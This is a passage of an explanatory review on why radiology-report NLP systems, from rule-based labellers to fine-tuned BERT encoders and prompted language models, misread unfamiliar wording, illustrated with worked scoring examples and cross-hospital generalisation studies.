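# Unfamiliar wording in radiology reports: why clinical language AI fails on it and what helps

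## What do these systems read, and what makes wording unfamiliar?

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) records what an X-ray or scan shows, and the clinicians treating the patient act on it. Hospitals and researchers also run software over reports to label images for training other models, page someone about an urgent finding, track recommended follow-up scans, or find patients for a study. This software depends heavily on the phrases that were common in the reports its developers had. When a radiologist words the same thing differently, the software can get it wrong, sometimes by reversing the meaning.

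### The parts of a report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format for US reports, and *RaLEs* (Zambrano Chaves, Bhaskhar and colleagues, 2023), a set of language tests built from radiology text, describes much the same order. A report opens with the *indication*, the reason for the scan, which usually comes from the treating clinician's written request. The *comparison* lists earlier scans, and a line or two on technique follows. The *findings* then describe the image in short, factual, present-tense sentences. The *impression* concludes the report with a diagnosis, or the possible diagnoses if there isn't a single one, and any further test the radiologist recommends.

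Anything the radiologist adds after signing the final report goes into an *addendum*. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, a study of missed and mislabelled findings, found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with addenda from January 2015 to March 2021. That is few for databases holding 13 million reports of all kinds, but an addendum may contain a correction to the original report.

Real reports follow this layout only loosely. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) covers some 227,000 reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Of these, 83.2% had an impression section, 12.2% had findings but no impression, and 4.6% had neither heading. For the last group, the team used the final section of the report. The hospital had templates, but they changed over the years, and radiologists could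 override them.

### Where the template stops

A radiology report can combine standard text with free writing, as at University Hospital Basel, where two radiology divisions switched to templates in January 2016. *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2023) compared reports from before and after the switch. Some templates were prefilled with normal findings, which radiologists changed where something was abnormal. Others worked by point and click. For CT, MRI and ultrasound, the templates covered only the findings section, and radiologists still dictated the impression as ordinary prose.

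To measure the effect, the Basel team converted each report into a list of 20 numbers reflecting its wording, then measured how widely reports of the same type scattered. Between 2014 and 2019 the scatter fell by 27.4% overall. It fell from 15.2 to 1.8 for one kind of MR angiography, but was 28.1 in both years for upright chest X-rays. These figures are rough because the team measured scatter after reducing the numbers to a two-dimensional map, using a method that keeps neighbours together but does not preserve distances. The chest X-ray result still matters because most of the research on report-reading software uses chest X-rays.

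Templates can also contain free text. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, describes a department whose 228 templates could combine pick lists, fill-in fields and dictated prose. In *Perceptions of radiologists on structured reporting for cancer imaging*, a European survey, 51.8% of the 114 radiologists who already used structured reports had no standardised language for things like the likelihood of cancer, so they chose their own wording under each heading.

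A *free-text comment* is any remark a clinician writes in their own words, whether in a report, an addendum, a comment box or an imaging request. The wording need not be original, because departments and individual doctors settle into a *house style* of templates, abbreviations and habitual phrases. Software built on one house style can do very well with it but have little basis for interpreting others.

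### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind still in wide use is the rule-based *report labeller*, a program that turns a written report into a fixed list of findings, each marked present, absent or uncertain. The best-known example comes from Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, at Stanford. It takes in the impression section and works in three steps:

1. It searches for mentions of 14 observations (12 pathologies, plus "support devices" and "no finding") using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled.
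2. It checks each mention against rules for doubt, then for denial, then for doubt again. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the observation positive; failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain; failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. An observation that never comes up stays blank.

In the example from Irvin and colleagues, the radiologist describes a "diffuse reticular pattern" that could come from infection or chronic scarring, reports no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and mentions old rib fractures. The labeller marks lung opacity and fracture as present, pneumonia as uncertain, and consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax as absent. The team used such labels to train image models on a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays without a person having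 to read every report. An error in labelling the text therefore becomes an error in the training data of models that process only images.

A *fine-tuned encoder* replaces the handwritten rules with a BERT-type language model, a neural network that represents each word as numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Developers train it further on labelled examples for one task. *CheXbert* (2020) does the same job as the Stanford labeller, but learned it from automatic labels combined with expert annotations. Other encoders label individual words. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, worked with reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital, where terms such as "dissection" or "pneumothorax" trigger highlighting or a pager message. Their encoder marks text that denies a finding, so that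 "no evidence of dissection" does not trigger a page. They cite their own earlier work, in which up to 40% of highlighted terms were false positives.

Encoders also help researchers assemble groups of patients. The one in *Dementia-related volumetric assessments in neuroradiology reports* extracts descriptions of brain volume from MRI reports for this purpose. Follow-up tracking similarly requires a program to find the sentences that recommend another scan. Such recommendations appeared in 10.4% of the 2,225 reports in *Recommendations for additional imaging of abdominal imaging examinations*.

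A *prompted language model* is a large general-purpose model that is given instructions, and perhaps a few examples, but no further training. Weng and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Chat a report and told it to delete the denials and leave everything else unchanged. Any alert term still in the text then counted as a real alert. Such a model can also fill in a form. In *Automatic structuring of radiology reports with on-premise open-source large language models*, a hospital ran Llama-2-70B, an older open model, on its own machines to turn narrative chest X-ray reports in English and German into 48 question-and-answer pairs.

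The fourth kind, the *vision-language model*, takes an image and text, such as a question about the image, and writes text in response. Wording matters both in the question a clinician types and in the reports from which the model learned to write. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* examines RadVLM, which drafts findings and impressions from chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed 100 of its drafts found the same stock sentences repeatedly and, in some cases, a finding on the wrong side of the body. Only one radiologist reviewed the drafts, so the results are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often they occur.

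### Counting the mistakes

Researchers usually score these systems by precision, recall and F1. Suppose 100 reports include 20 that describe a pneumothorax. A program flags 19 reports, of which 15 are right and 4 are false alarms, and it misses 5 true cases. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, 15/19 or 0.79. *Recall* is the share of true cases found, 15/20 or 0.75. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

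$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.79 \times 0.75}{0.79 + 0.75} \approx 0.77$$

This formula leaves out the 76 reports that the program correctly left alone, so F1 can drop simply because pneumothorax is less common. At a hospital where only 4 reports in 100 describe a pneumothorax, the same program still finds three quarters of them (3) and still raises a false alarm on about 5% of the rest (about 5). Precision drops to 3/8 and F1 to 0.50, even though the reports describe pneumothorax in the same way and the program reads them as well as before.

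Scores also depend on what counts as a "case". Irvin and colleagues compute separate F1 scores for detecting that a report mentions a finding, recognising denials, and recognising doubt. A system can score well on mentions but poorly on doubt.

### Three changes that travel together

*Distribution shift* is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Input that differs from the training data in this way is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For radiology reports, it helps to distinguish three kinds of shift.

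One kind of unfamiliar wording expresses the same meaning in a new way. For example, a labeller built on reports that use "no metastasis" may be applied at a hospital where radiologists type "(–) metastasis". Both phrases describe the same finding and should get the same label.

Another is a different mix of diseases, as in the pneumothorax arithmetic. The two big public chest X-ray collections differ greatly in this mix. In the Stanford data, 40.3% of studies are labelled positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), against 23.3% in the Boston data of Johnson and colleagues. Support devices such as tubes and pacemakers appear in 56.4% of the Stanford studies and 28.8% of the Boston ones, and "no finding" in 8.9% and 33.0%. Part of the reason is surely that the Boston set covers people who came through the emergency department, while the Stanford set covers inpatients and outpatients.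 But rule-based labellers produced these counts from the report text, so differences in wording may also explain some of the gap.

In the remaining kind of unfamiliarity, the wording is the same but the label differs. If a radiologist writes that an infarct "cannot be excluded", the Stanford scheme would label the finding uncertain, as would *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020), whose annotators sorted sentences into yes, no and maybe. Weng and colleagues grouped it with definite findings because their purpose was to decide whether a pager should go off, and a possible infarct is reason enough. Schemes can also differ on findings that a report doesn't mention. The Stanford labeller leaves them blank, whereas *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) gives a negative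 label to any finding without a positive or uncertain mention. None of these choices is a mistake, but a model trained under one scheme and scored under another will lose marks for sentences it handled as its developers intended.

Moving to a new hospital usually changes the wording, the disease mix and the labelling all at once, because different people write the reports, different patients are scanned and different people set the labelling rules. A drop in performance at a second hospital is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording. *RaLEs* includes a test that trains models on Boston reports and evaluates them on Stanford reports under a single annotation scheme. This removes most of the difference in labelling, but it doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of disease mix.

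### Where unfamiliar wording comes from

Reports from another specialty can be as unfamiliar to a system as reports from another hospital. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* counted 205,048 distinct words in about 127,000 head MRI reports, against roughly 6,500 in a collection of about 161,000 chest X-ray reports. The MRI reports are much longer, and their total presumably includes misspellings and measurements, but a method that works on chest X-ray reports has still had a comparatively easy vocabulary to handle. The range of wording is narrower still when only a few people wrote the reports, and the dementia study cautions that its reports came from a few subspecialised neuroradiologists at one provider.

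Abbreviations regularly introduce new strings. The American College of Radiology asks doctors to limit them because they are ambiguous, but doctors still write "ptx" for pneumothorax and "R/O" for "rule out". Telegraphic notes don't use full sentences at all. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, the earlier study from the Taiwanese group, found 2,763 denials by symbol or abbreviation in 6,000 reports, most of which used a minus sign or something similar in brackets. Those reports also contained 16,374 denials in sentence form, 95.1% of which began with "no", "without", "not" or "none". A model trained on that hospital's reports could learn its habits thoroughly and still be exposed to very few ways of expressing a denial.

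Dictation adds errors to reports. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*, which concerns pathology reports, describes speech-recognition text as noisier than typed text. In radiology, *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* found that an average of 4.1 words per report were added or deleted during proofreading, with twice as many in the impression as in the findings. Many of those edits must be changes of mind rather than dictation errors. Software that runs on preliminary reports processes the text before any of these edits are made.

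The degree of certainty a hedge conveys varies from person to person. *Communication in radiology* cites an experiment in which radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly on how to rank 15 expressions of probability from most to least certain. If a phrase's intended readers disagree on how much certainty it expresses, there may be no single correct label for a model to learn.

Changing the language removes most of the cues at once. The German labeller could not reuse the English rules for denial and doubt, so its developers had to supply German phrases such as "kann ausgeschlossen werden" ("can be excluded") and "unwahrscheinlich" ("unlikely").

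Templates also lack fields for some remarks. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of brain tumour reports, the structured reports did not explicitly cover tumour texture, while the free-style reports described cysts, solid areas and dead tissue. A radiologist who wants to record such details has to put them in a comment. The free text that remains in structured reports may therefore contain a higher proportion of unusual content, though the pilot did not test this.

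The table shows how much the wording can vary for the same finding. All six entries are invented, and all mean that the patient has no pneumothorax.

| Wording | Where it might come from |
|---|---|
| There is no pneumothorax. | Ordinary dictated prose |
| Pneumothorax: none | A template field |
| (–) PTX | A telegraphic note |
| Both lungs fully expanded out to the chest wall. | A radiologist describing the image without naming the condition |
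| No new motor thorax. | A speech recognition error |
| Kein Pneumothorax. | A German report |

A search for the word "pneumothorax" finds three of the six entries, but in the German one it misses the negation unless the software has been programmed to recognize "kein". The table deliberately omits "no definite pneumothorax" because some radiologists would mean the same thing by it and others something weaker. Whoever writes the labelling rules has to choose between "absent" and "uncertain" for that phrase.

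## Why does unfamiliar wording cause errors?

Report labellers and language models do more than search for a keyword such as "pneumothorax", but they still rely on a source of wording, such as a phrase list or a set of labelled reports. The kind of error an unfamiliar phrase causes depends on that source.

### Phrases missing from a list

The rule-based Stanford labeller finds only the phrases that radiologists thought to put on its list. *CheXbert* reports that the labeller left cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) blank when a report described a "mildly enlarged heart" and when a radiologist misspelled the term as "cariomegaly".

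The labeller of Irvin and colleagues marks a finding as "positive" by default, so when it misses a denial, it reports a disease that the radiologist said was absent. In "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", it found the fracture but failed to connect it to the "no", and marked a fracture as present. A gap in the list of findings has the opposite effect and causes the labeller to miss a disease.

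The program in *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* has a riskier default. It labels every report "no finding" unless it marks something other than a support device as positive or uncertain. If a radiologist describes the only abnormality in unlisted words, the program labels the report as normal. Few abnormal reports were labeled "no finding" in the developers' test on 900 reports. The specificity of 0.983 for that label implies about 13 of the 779 abnormal reports. Most abnormal reports probably mention several problems, and the program needs to catch only one.

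Error rates vary widely between findings. In the same test, the German program found 99.9% of pneumothorax mentions but only 71% of cardiomegaly mentions. Pneumothorax has more or less one name, but radiologists describe heart size in many ways, including "Herz normal groß" ("heart of normal size"), which denies cardiomegaly without naming it or using a negative word. The developers had written separate lists of positive, negative and uncertain phrases to deal with this. They discarded any new phrases they found while annotating the test reports, so 71% is a fair estimate of how well the lists work on new text from the same hospital.

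### Words without a weight

A statistical classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list. The simplest kind, logistic regression on a "bag of words", ignores word order and gives each word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a text, plus a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

As an invented example, a classifier for pneumothorax is trained at a hospital where radiologists write either "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". Its bias is −1 because most patients don't have a pneumothorax. "Pneumothorax" has a weight of +3 and "no" has a weight of −5. A word that never appeared in the training reports has a weight of 0, because training gave it no other value. The classifier raises an alarm when the probability is above 0.5.

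| Comment | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | −1 − 5 + 3 = −3 | 0.05 | Correct |
| Pneumothorax has resolved | −1 + 3 + 0 + 0 = +2 | 0.88 | False alarm |
| Collapsed lung | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 | 0.27 | Missed |

Both errors occur because the unfamiliar words score zero. "Resolved" should cancel the +3 but contributes nothing. "Collapsed lung", here meaning a pneumothorax, scores the same as an empty comment box.

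Familiar words can also cause errors. If "rib" and "fracture" have zero weight for this task, "Pneumothorax, no rib fracture" scores −3, so the classifier misses a pneumothorax that the radiologist explicitly reported. The −5 weight for "no" worked only because "no" always referred to the pneumothorax in the training reports.

### Words that merely accompany a finding

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) illustrates this problem with a bag-of-words classifier for film reviews, in which four words were strong predictors of a positive review. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" express praise, but "animated" and "spielberg" had simply appeared in favourable reviews. Radiology templates create the same kind of link by repeating the same neutral phrases beside the same conclusions thousands of times.

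Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looked for such links in a classifier that sorts the Boston chest X-ray reports into "finding" and "no finding". A pretrained text encoder turns each report into a list of numbers, and a final layer of weights chooses the class. The team set the starting weights for each class to the encoder's numbers for the class name. After training, they checked which medically neutral phrases the weights had moved towards. For "no finding", these included "chest examination" and "chest radiograph". Normal reports often said that the examination had shown nothing wrong, whereas reports of disease tended to name the disease.

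The team then wrote a sentence saying that both the chest examination and the chest radiograph showed signs of disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". They designed that sentence to cause an error, so it shows only that the error can happen. Adding "chest examination" to every report gives a better idea of the typical effect, which was small. Recall for "finding" fell by 2.2% and recall for "no finding" rose by 2.1%.

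A single irrelevant word can do much more damage in a prompted language model. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender is not evidence. They asked each question twice, changing one gender word in the prompt and leaving the summary alone. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Hypertension had the highest rate, and its answers were no more consistent than coin tosses, which disagree half the time. The gender words are familiar ones, and larger models may do better. But if a common, irrelevant word can change the answer, correct answers on routine reports don't show that the model is using the right words.

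### Rare terms in pieces

Neural language models avoid the invented classifier's zero weights because they can break any unknown word into known pieces. *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Words common in that text end up whole, and rare ones stay in fragments.

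A vocabulary built from general English can split medical words into odd fragments. GPT-2's vocabulary splits "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) into "cons", "olid" and "ation", and "bronchovasculature" into seven pieces. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) found that BERT splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", which breaks up the ending "-itis" that signals inflammation. The drug name "naloxone" becomes four pieces, according to *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020). In a sample of medical text, *CharacterBERT* (2020) found that BERT's general vocabulary splits about 13% of word occurrences that a medical vocabulary keeps whole.

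It's less clear how much harm this does. Warr and colleagues trained small models to write a report's conclusion from its findings, using vocabularies built from radiology reports, medical abstracts or general text. They scored the models by running a report labeller on the generated and real conclusions and comparing the labels. Without pretraining, the average F1 on Boston chest X-ray reports was 0.514 with the radiology vocabulary, 0.480 with the medical one and 0.399 with the general one. After pretraining on medical abstracts, the first two were almost level at 0.521 and 0.518, but the general one reached only 0.417. On chest CT reports, however, the general vocabulary caught up with the radiology one, scoring 0.568 against 0.564. A model can evidently learn what the fragments mean together, but doesn't always do so. Some of the gap may be due to batch size, which the team varied between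 vocabularies to fit the available memory. Writing a summary is also a different task from labelling.

Outside medicine, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, tested four language models on seven general tasks and computed a penalty for the split words in each input. With the best-performing versions of the penalty, inputs that led to wrong answers had significantly higher penalties in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They claim only a correlation, and call splitting a weak cause of errors. Even this may overstate the effect of splitting, because the words that get split are mostly rare, and a model's training includes fewer examples of rare words however it divides them.

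Splitting words into pieces can also help a model recognise misspellings. A BERT model in *CheXbert* recognised "cariomegaly", which the phrase list had missed, presumably because the misspelling shares some pieces with the correct spelling, "cardiomegaly".

### Mistakes copied from another program

That BERT model had learned from *silver labels*, which are training labels produced by another program instead of a human expert. The rule-based Stanford labeller had produced them for about 190,000 reports. On reports held back from training, the model reproduced the labeller's output with an F1 of 0.977. Against radiologists' labels on Boston reports, it scored 0.755. The two tests differed in both the hospital and the source of the correct answers, so the drop can't be attributed only to errors copied from the labeller. The F1 of 0.977 measures only how well the model imitates the labeller,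 but a developer without expert labels could easily mistake it for accuracy.

Like the labeller, the model left cardiomegaly blank for "mildly enlarged heart", and marked it as present when a radiologist wrote that the heart was slightly larger but still within the normal range. Both programs also recorded a support device for "interval removal of PICC lines" (a type of long intravenous line), although the lines were no longer there. The model avoided some of the labeller's mistakes, such as missing the doubt in "cannot be entirely excluded", but made new ones. For example, it marked "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as uncertain, probably because of the "and/or". Overall, it did slightly better than the labeller it had learned from, which scored 0.743 on the same Boston reports.

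Silver labels therefore have a particular weakness with unusual wording. A phrase list misses the same phrase every time, so a model trained on its labels learns the wrong answer, and more reports of the same kind reinforce the error. If the misses were random, a model trained on many reports could average them out. The final CheXbert model was trained further on reports labelled by radiologists, with some rewording added, and it labelled "mildly enlarged heart" correctly.

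In *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler*, a model trained to detect pneumothorax in X-ray images reached an area under the curve of 0.858 with labels extracted from reports, compared with 0.934 with manual labels. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a detector that ranks every image with the condition above every image without it. The labeler's developers suggest that noisier labels caused the difference. That is hard to reconcile with their figures, since the extracted labels matched more than 99% of both the positive and the negative manual labels. The manual labels were also partly based on the images, so the difference doesn't only reflect how a program interprets text.

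### What pretraining repairs

A model such as BERT is trained on a large amount of text before it is given any labelled reports. During this *pretraining*, it learns to assign similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. A classifier built on top applies its weights to these numbers instead of to separate words, so what it learns about one word carries over to words with similar numbers.

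In the invented example, suppose that "collapsed lung" has 80% of what the classifier responds to in "pneumothorax". The phrase then adds 2.4 to the score instead of 0, which brings the score to +1.4 and raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.80. The classifier now detects the pneumothorax, even though the phrase was in none of the labelled reports it was trained on. It may also do better on "pneumothorax has resolved", because BERT's numbers for a word depend on the words around it.

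Words that appear in similar contexts can still have different meanings. "Enlarging" and "shrinking" can both describe an effusion, and so can "left" and "right". Pretraining may give such words similar representations even though a clinician would act differently on each.

Pretraining also doesn't teach a model how to assign the labels. In the *CheXbert* experiments, keeping BERT's pretrained layers fixed and training only the final layer on radiologists' labels gave an F1 of 0.396 for the better of two versions. Training all the layers on the same reports raised it to 0.705. Some of what the model had to learn was labeling convention that general text doesn't contain. For example, one report described the outline of the central chest as "unchanged", and the correct label for enlargement there was "uncertain", because an outline unchanged from an earlier scan could be normal or abnormal.

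Training on the task can even undo some of the repair. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that misleading correlations in the training data make a model represent unrelated words as similar. A stock phrase from normal reports could therefore end up close to words that mean "normal". Where silver labels consistently mark a phrase as blank, as they do with "mildly enlarged heart", a pretrained model learns to do the same.

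### Confidence on unfamiliar text

All of these errors can come with high probabilities. "Pneumothorax has resolved" got a probability of 0.88, and the French comment "Absence de pneumothorax" would get the same, because the invented classifier has no weight for "absence" or "de". If a long French report used the word "pneumothorax" three times, each time to deny one, and the classifier counted every use, the score would be −1 + 9 = 8 and the probability would be 0.9997, even though the classifier was not trained on French.

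Larger models usually end in a similar calculation. For most findings, CheXbert chooses between blank, positive, negative and uncertain. It computes a score for each option and converts the scores to probabilities, typically with the *softmax* formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the four scores are 4, 1, 0 and −1. The first option gets a probability of 0.93. Now suppose a strange comment fits all four options badly and every score drops by 10, to −6, −9, −10 and −11. The first option still gets 0.93, so the probabilities don't show that all four options fitted badly.

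The model has no option for "unlike the training reports", so it has to divide its probability among the answers it has. "Uncertain" describes the radiologist's doubt about the patient, not the model's difficulty with the sentence, and "blank" means that the report doesn't mention the finding. Unfamiliar text doesn't always produce a confident answer, but a confident answer isn't evidence that the text was familiar. A warning about unfamiliar text therefore has to come from some other measurement or an added check.

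### A case from epilepsy clinics

Text from a new source rarely differs only in wording, so it helps to know which differences are associated with a model's errors. Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, using clinic notes about epilepsy rather than radiology reports. Such notes are longer and looser than radiology reports, and they include what patients said as well as what tests showed.

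The team had fine-tuned BERT-type models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The models classified each patient as seizure-free, not seizure-free or impossible to classify, and extracted the text that gave the seizure frequency and the text that dated the last seizure. The team then tested the models, with no further training, on 300 other notes by the specialists, 100 by general neurologists and 100 by doctors outside neurology, all from the same institution. They also tested the models on 100 notes by an epilepsy specialist at the University of Michigan.

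On the Michigan notes, agreement with human judgement on seizure freedom fell by 0.12. Scores on the two extraction tasks barely changed, at 0.89 for seizure frequency and 0.87 for the last seizure, compared with 0.90 and 0.88 on the specialists' notes at Pennsylvania. One likely reason is that extracting "3 seizures in the last 6 months" mostly requires finding one phrase, while judging whether someone is seizure-free can depend on the whole passage.

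Changing the author within Pennsylvania hurt performance more than changing the hospital. Agreement on seizure freedom fell by 0.17 from the specialists' notes to the general neurologists' and by another 0.12 for the other doctors' notes. To see why, Xie and colleagues measured how closely each test note resembled the training notes. They compared the sentence containing the answer and the text around it separately, measuring similarity in spelling by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences.

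Notes that the models classified correctly were more like the training notes on three of the four measures. The text around the answer mattered most for classification, and the answer sentence for extraction. The groups of authors differed most consistently in the meaning of the surrounding text, perhaps because a cardiologist may mention a seizure in passing and then move on to the heart. So some of the unfamiliarity came from what the doctors wrote about, not just how they phrased it. Nobody could classify 8% of the specialists' notes, compared with 35% of notes by doctors outside neurology.

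The 0.12 fall at Michigan is harder to attribute. Xie and colleagues didn't trace it to wording because privacy restrictions ruled out the similarity analysis there. Their software first extracted a passage from each note for the models to process, and 15% of the Michigan passages lacked some of the correct information. One author also judged the Michigan answers by reviewing the models' output, which is a looser test than comparing them with annotations made in advance.

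### Do the errors fall on the cases that matter most?

If free-text comments mostly hold what the templates leave out, unfamiliar wording would be concentrated in unusual cases, where the software has the least experience of it and a mistake may do the patient more harm. An average score would then be a less reliable guide to the risk than if the wording were spread evenly over all patients.

High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on reports with unusual comments. Suppose software handles 98% of 950 routine reports correctly but only 70% of 50 reports with unusual comments. It makes 19 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. Its overall accuracy is 96.6%, but the unusual reports account for 44% of the errors despite being only 5% of the total.

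In the epilepsy study, an average score hid a decline in performance. The models scored 0.12 higher at extracting seizure frequency from notes by doctors outside neurology than from specialists' notes. Yet across the two extraction tasks, they were worse on the non-neurologists' notes at matching the answer when there was one. The score rose because only 7% of these notes stated a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists', and the models remained good at recognising when there was nothing to extract.

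Olthof, van Ooijen and Cornelissen (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing in Radiology*, offer weaker support. They trained four kinds of neural network on Dutch reports, and all four did better on short reports about minor injuries than on chest reports, whose length varied more. But 36% of the injury test reports were positive, compared with 16% of the chest test reports, so wording may not explain the difference in performance.

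The German labeller's results suggest otherwise. Its largest loss was on heart size, a routine comment that appeared in 752 of the 900 test reports. It missed roughly 218 of those mentions and perhaps one mention of pneumothorax, which is often the more urgent finding. In that test, errors were most common for findings that radiologists worded in many ways, even if the findings were ordinary, so an unusual finding with a well-known name might cause few errors.

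None of these studies recorded whether comments were concentrated in unusual cases. To check, radiologists could sort a sample of reports by how unusual and how urgent each case was, without seeing the software's output. Within each group, researchers would then compare error rates for reports with and without comments. The argument fails if comments are just as common in routine cases as in unusual ones, or if the software handles comments equally well in both kinds of case.

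## How much accuracy is lost on another hospital's reports?

When researchers train a program on one hospital's reports and test it on another's, the reported drop in its score ranges from almost nothing to about two thirds. These losses are hard to compare because only some studies kept the same labelling rules at both hospitals, and the patients nearly always differed. Most of the tests date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are now old, so their scores are out of date, but newer tests are hard to compare for the same reasons.

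### Urgent findings in Atlanta and at the Mayo Clinic

In *Natural Language Processing Model for Identifying Critical Findings*, Banerjee, Davis and colleagues (2022) built a program to flag reports of life-threatening findings. They took an encoder pretrained on medical text, trained it further on 3 million radiology reports from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, and then trained it to sort emergency-department reports into critical, acute and non-acute. They tested it on 3,819 other Emory reports and on 2,039 reports from the Mayo Clinic.

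Averaged over all reports, F1 was 0.96 at Emory and 0.87 at Mayo. For critical reports alone, it fell from 0.88 to 0.65. Recall fell more than precision, from 0.84 to 0.54 compared with 0.92 to 0.81. The overall average fell less because 83% of the Mayo reports were non-acute, and the program handled those well. The Mayo set contained only 24 critical reports, of which the program found 13 and missed 11. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 0.72.

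The team tested one version of the program on the impression alone and another on the impression plus the reason for the exam. At Emory, the two versions scored 0.73 and 0.88 on critical reports. At Mayo, all twelve published figures are identical for both versions to two decimal places, which looks more like a copying mistake than a result. If the Mayo figures belong to the impression-only version, its overall average was 0.87 at both hospitals. Its recall on critical reports fell from 0.68 to 0.54, but with 24 cases that difference could easily be chance.

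An ordinary BERT model, trained without the 3 million extra reports, matched the specialised model's overall score of 0.96 at Emory when both had the reason for the exam. At Mayo it scored only 0.69 overall, and its F1 on critical reports fell from 0.83 to 0.27. A developer with only Emory data would have had little reason to expect this drop.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to differences in language and the small number of critical reports in training. They didn't test either explanation, and the patients differed too. Emory's critical reports were mostly about injuries, but injury words were rare in Mayo's. In one missed case, the program correctly gave weight to "perforation" (here, a hole in the bowel), but the patient had a pancreas transplant, and words such as "inflammation" shifted its answer towards non-acute. None of these words is unusual in a radiology report,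 though the combination may have been new to the program.

Different people also chose the correct answers for each hospital's reports. Five trainee radiologists labelled the Emory reports under supervision, and two senior doctors labelled the Mayo reports.

Some of the errors may have had a cause other than unfamiliar wording. When the program had only the findings section, 6% of the Mayo reports it flagged as acute were acute, compared with the 16% expected from picking reports at random. Unfamiliar wording should bring a program's results closer to random picking, but not make them worse than that. One possible cause is the software that split the reports into sections, which relied on a list of headings drawn from Emory reports.

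### The same labelling rules at two hospitals

*Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning* (Mottin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner but much smaller comparison, with about 120 reports on cancer patients from each of five Swiss teaching hospitals. The team classified each report's conclusion by RECIST, a standard that sorts response to treatment into four categories: the tumours have disappeared, shrunk, stayed stable or grown. Every hospital chose reports from the same six kinds of cancer, and its experts followed the same labelling guidelines. The team discarded reports on which the experts couldn't agree.

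They then swapped models between the two French-speaking hospitals, Geneva and Lausanne. The table gives the accuracy of each model.

| Task | Tested on reports from | Model from the same hospital | Model from the other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing or not | Geneva | 89% | 80% |
| Growing or not | Lausanne | 90% | 85% |
| Four categories | Geneva | 83% | 69% |
| Four categories | Lausanne | 87% | 78% |

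Each row compares two models on the same reports. This is fairer than comparing one model on two hospitals' reports, because one hospital's reports may be harder for any model. In every row, the model from another hospital scored 5 to 14 points lower.

Part of that gap is an artefact of how the team chose its methods. For each hospital and task, they picked whichever of seven methods scored best on that hospital's own reports, so the home scores are probably higher than they would be on new reports from the same hospital. The samples are also small, and a 5-point difference amounts to only six reports. The two hospitals still differed in their mix of answers too, with growing tumours in 47% of the Lausanne reports and 33% of the Geneva ones.

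Even so, wording may well be a cause of the drop. These models weighted words and word fragments, much like the invented pneumothorax classifier, so a new word gave them little information. Mottin and colleagues traced many of the errors within each hospital to words that occurred only once in the whole dataset, and considered differences in writing style the main cause of errors after the swap. CamemBERT, a pretrained French encoder, did about as well as the best older methods at each hospital, but they gave no results for it after a swap, so the study can't show whether pretraining would have prevented the drop.

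### The same hospital, different scans

A program can lose as much accuracy on reports from the same hospital if they describe a different kind of scan. In *RadAdapt*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on 25,122 head CT reports from a single hospital to write a report's impression from its findings, then tested it on that hospital's reports of other kinds of scan.

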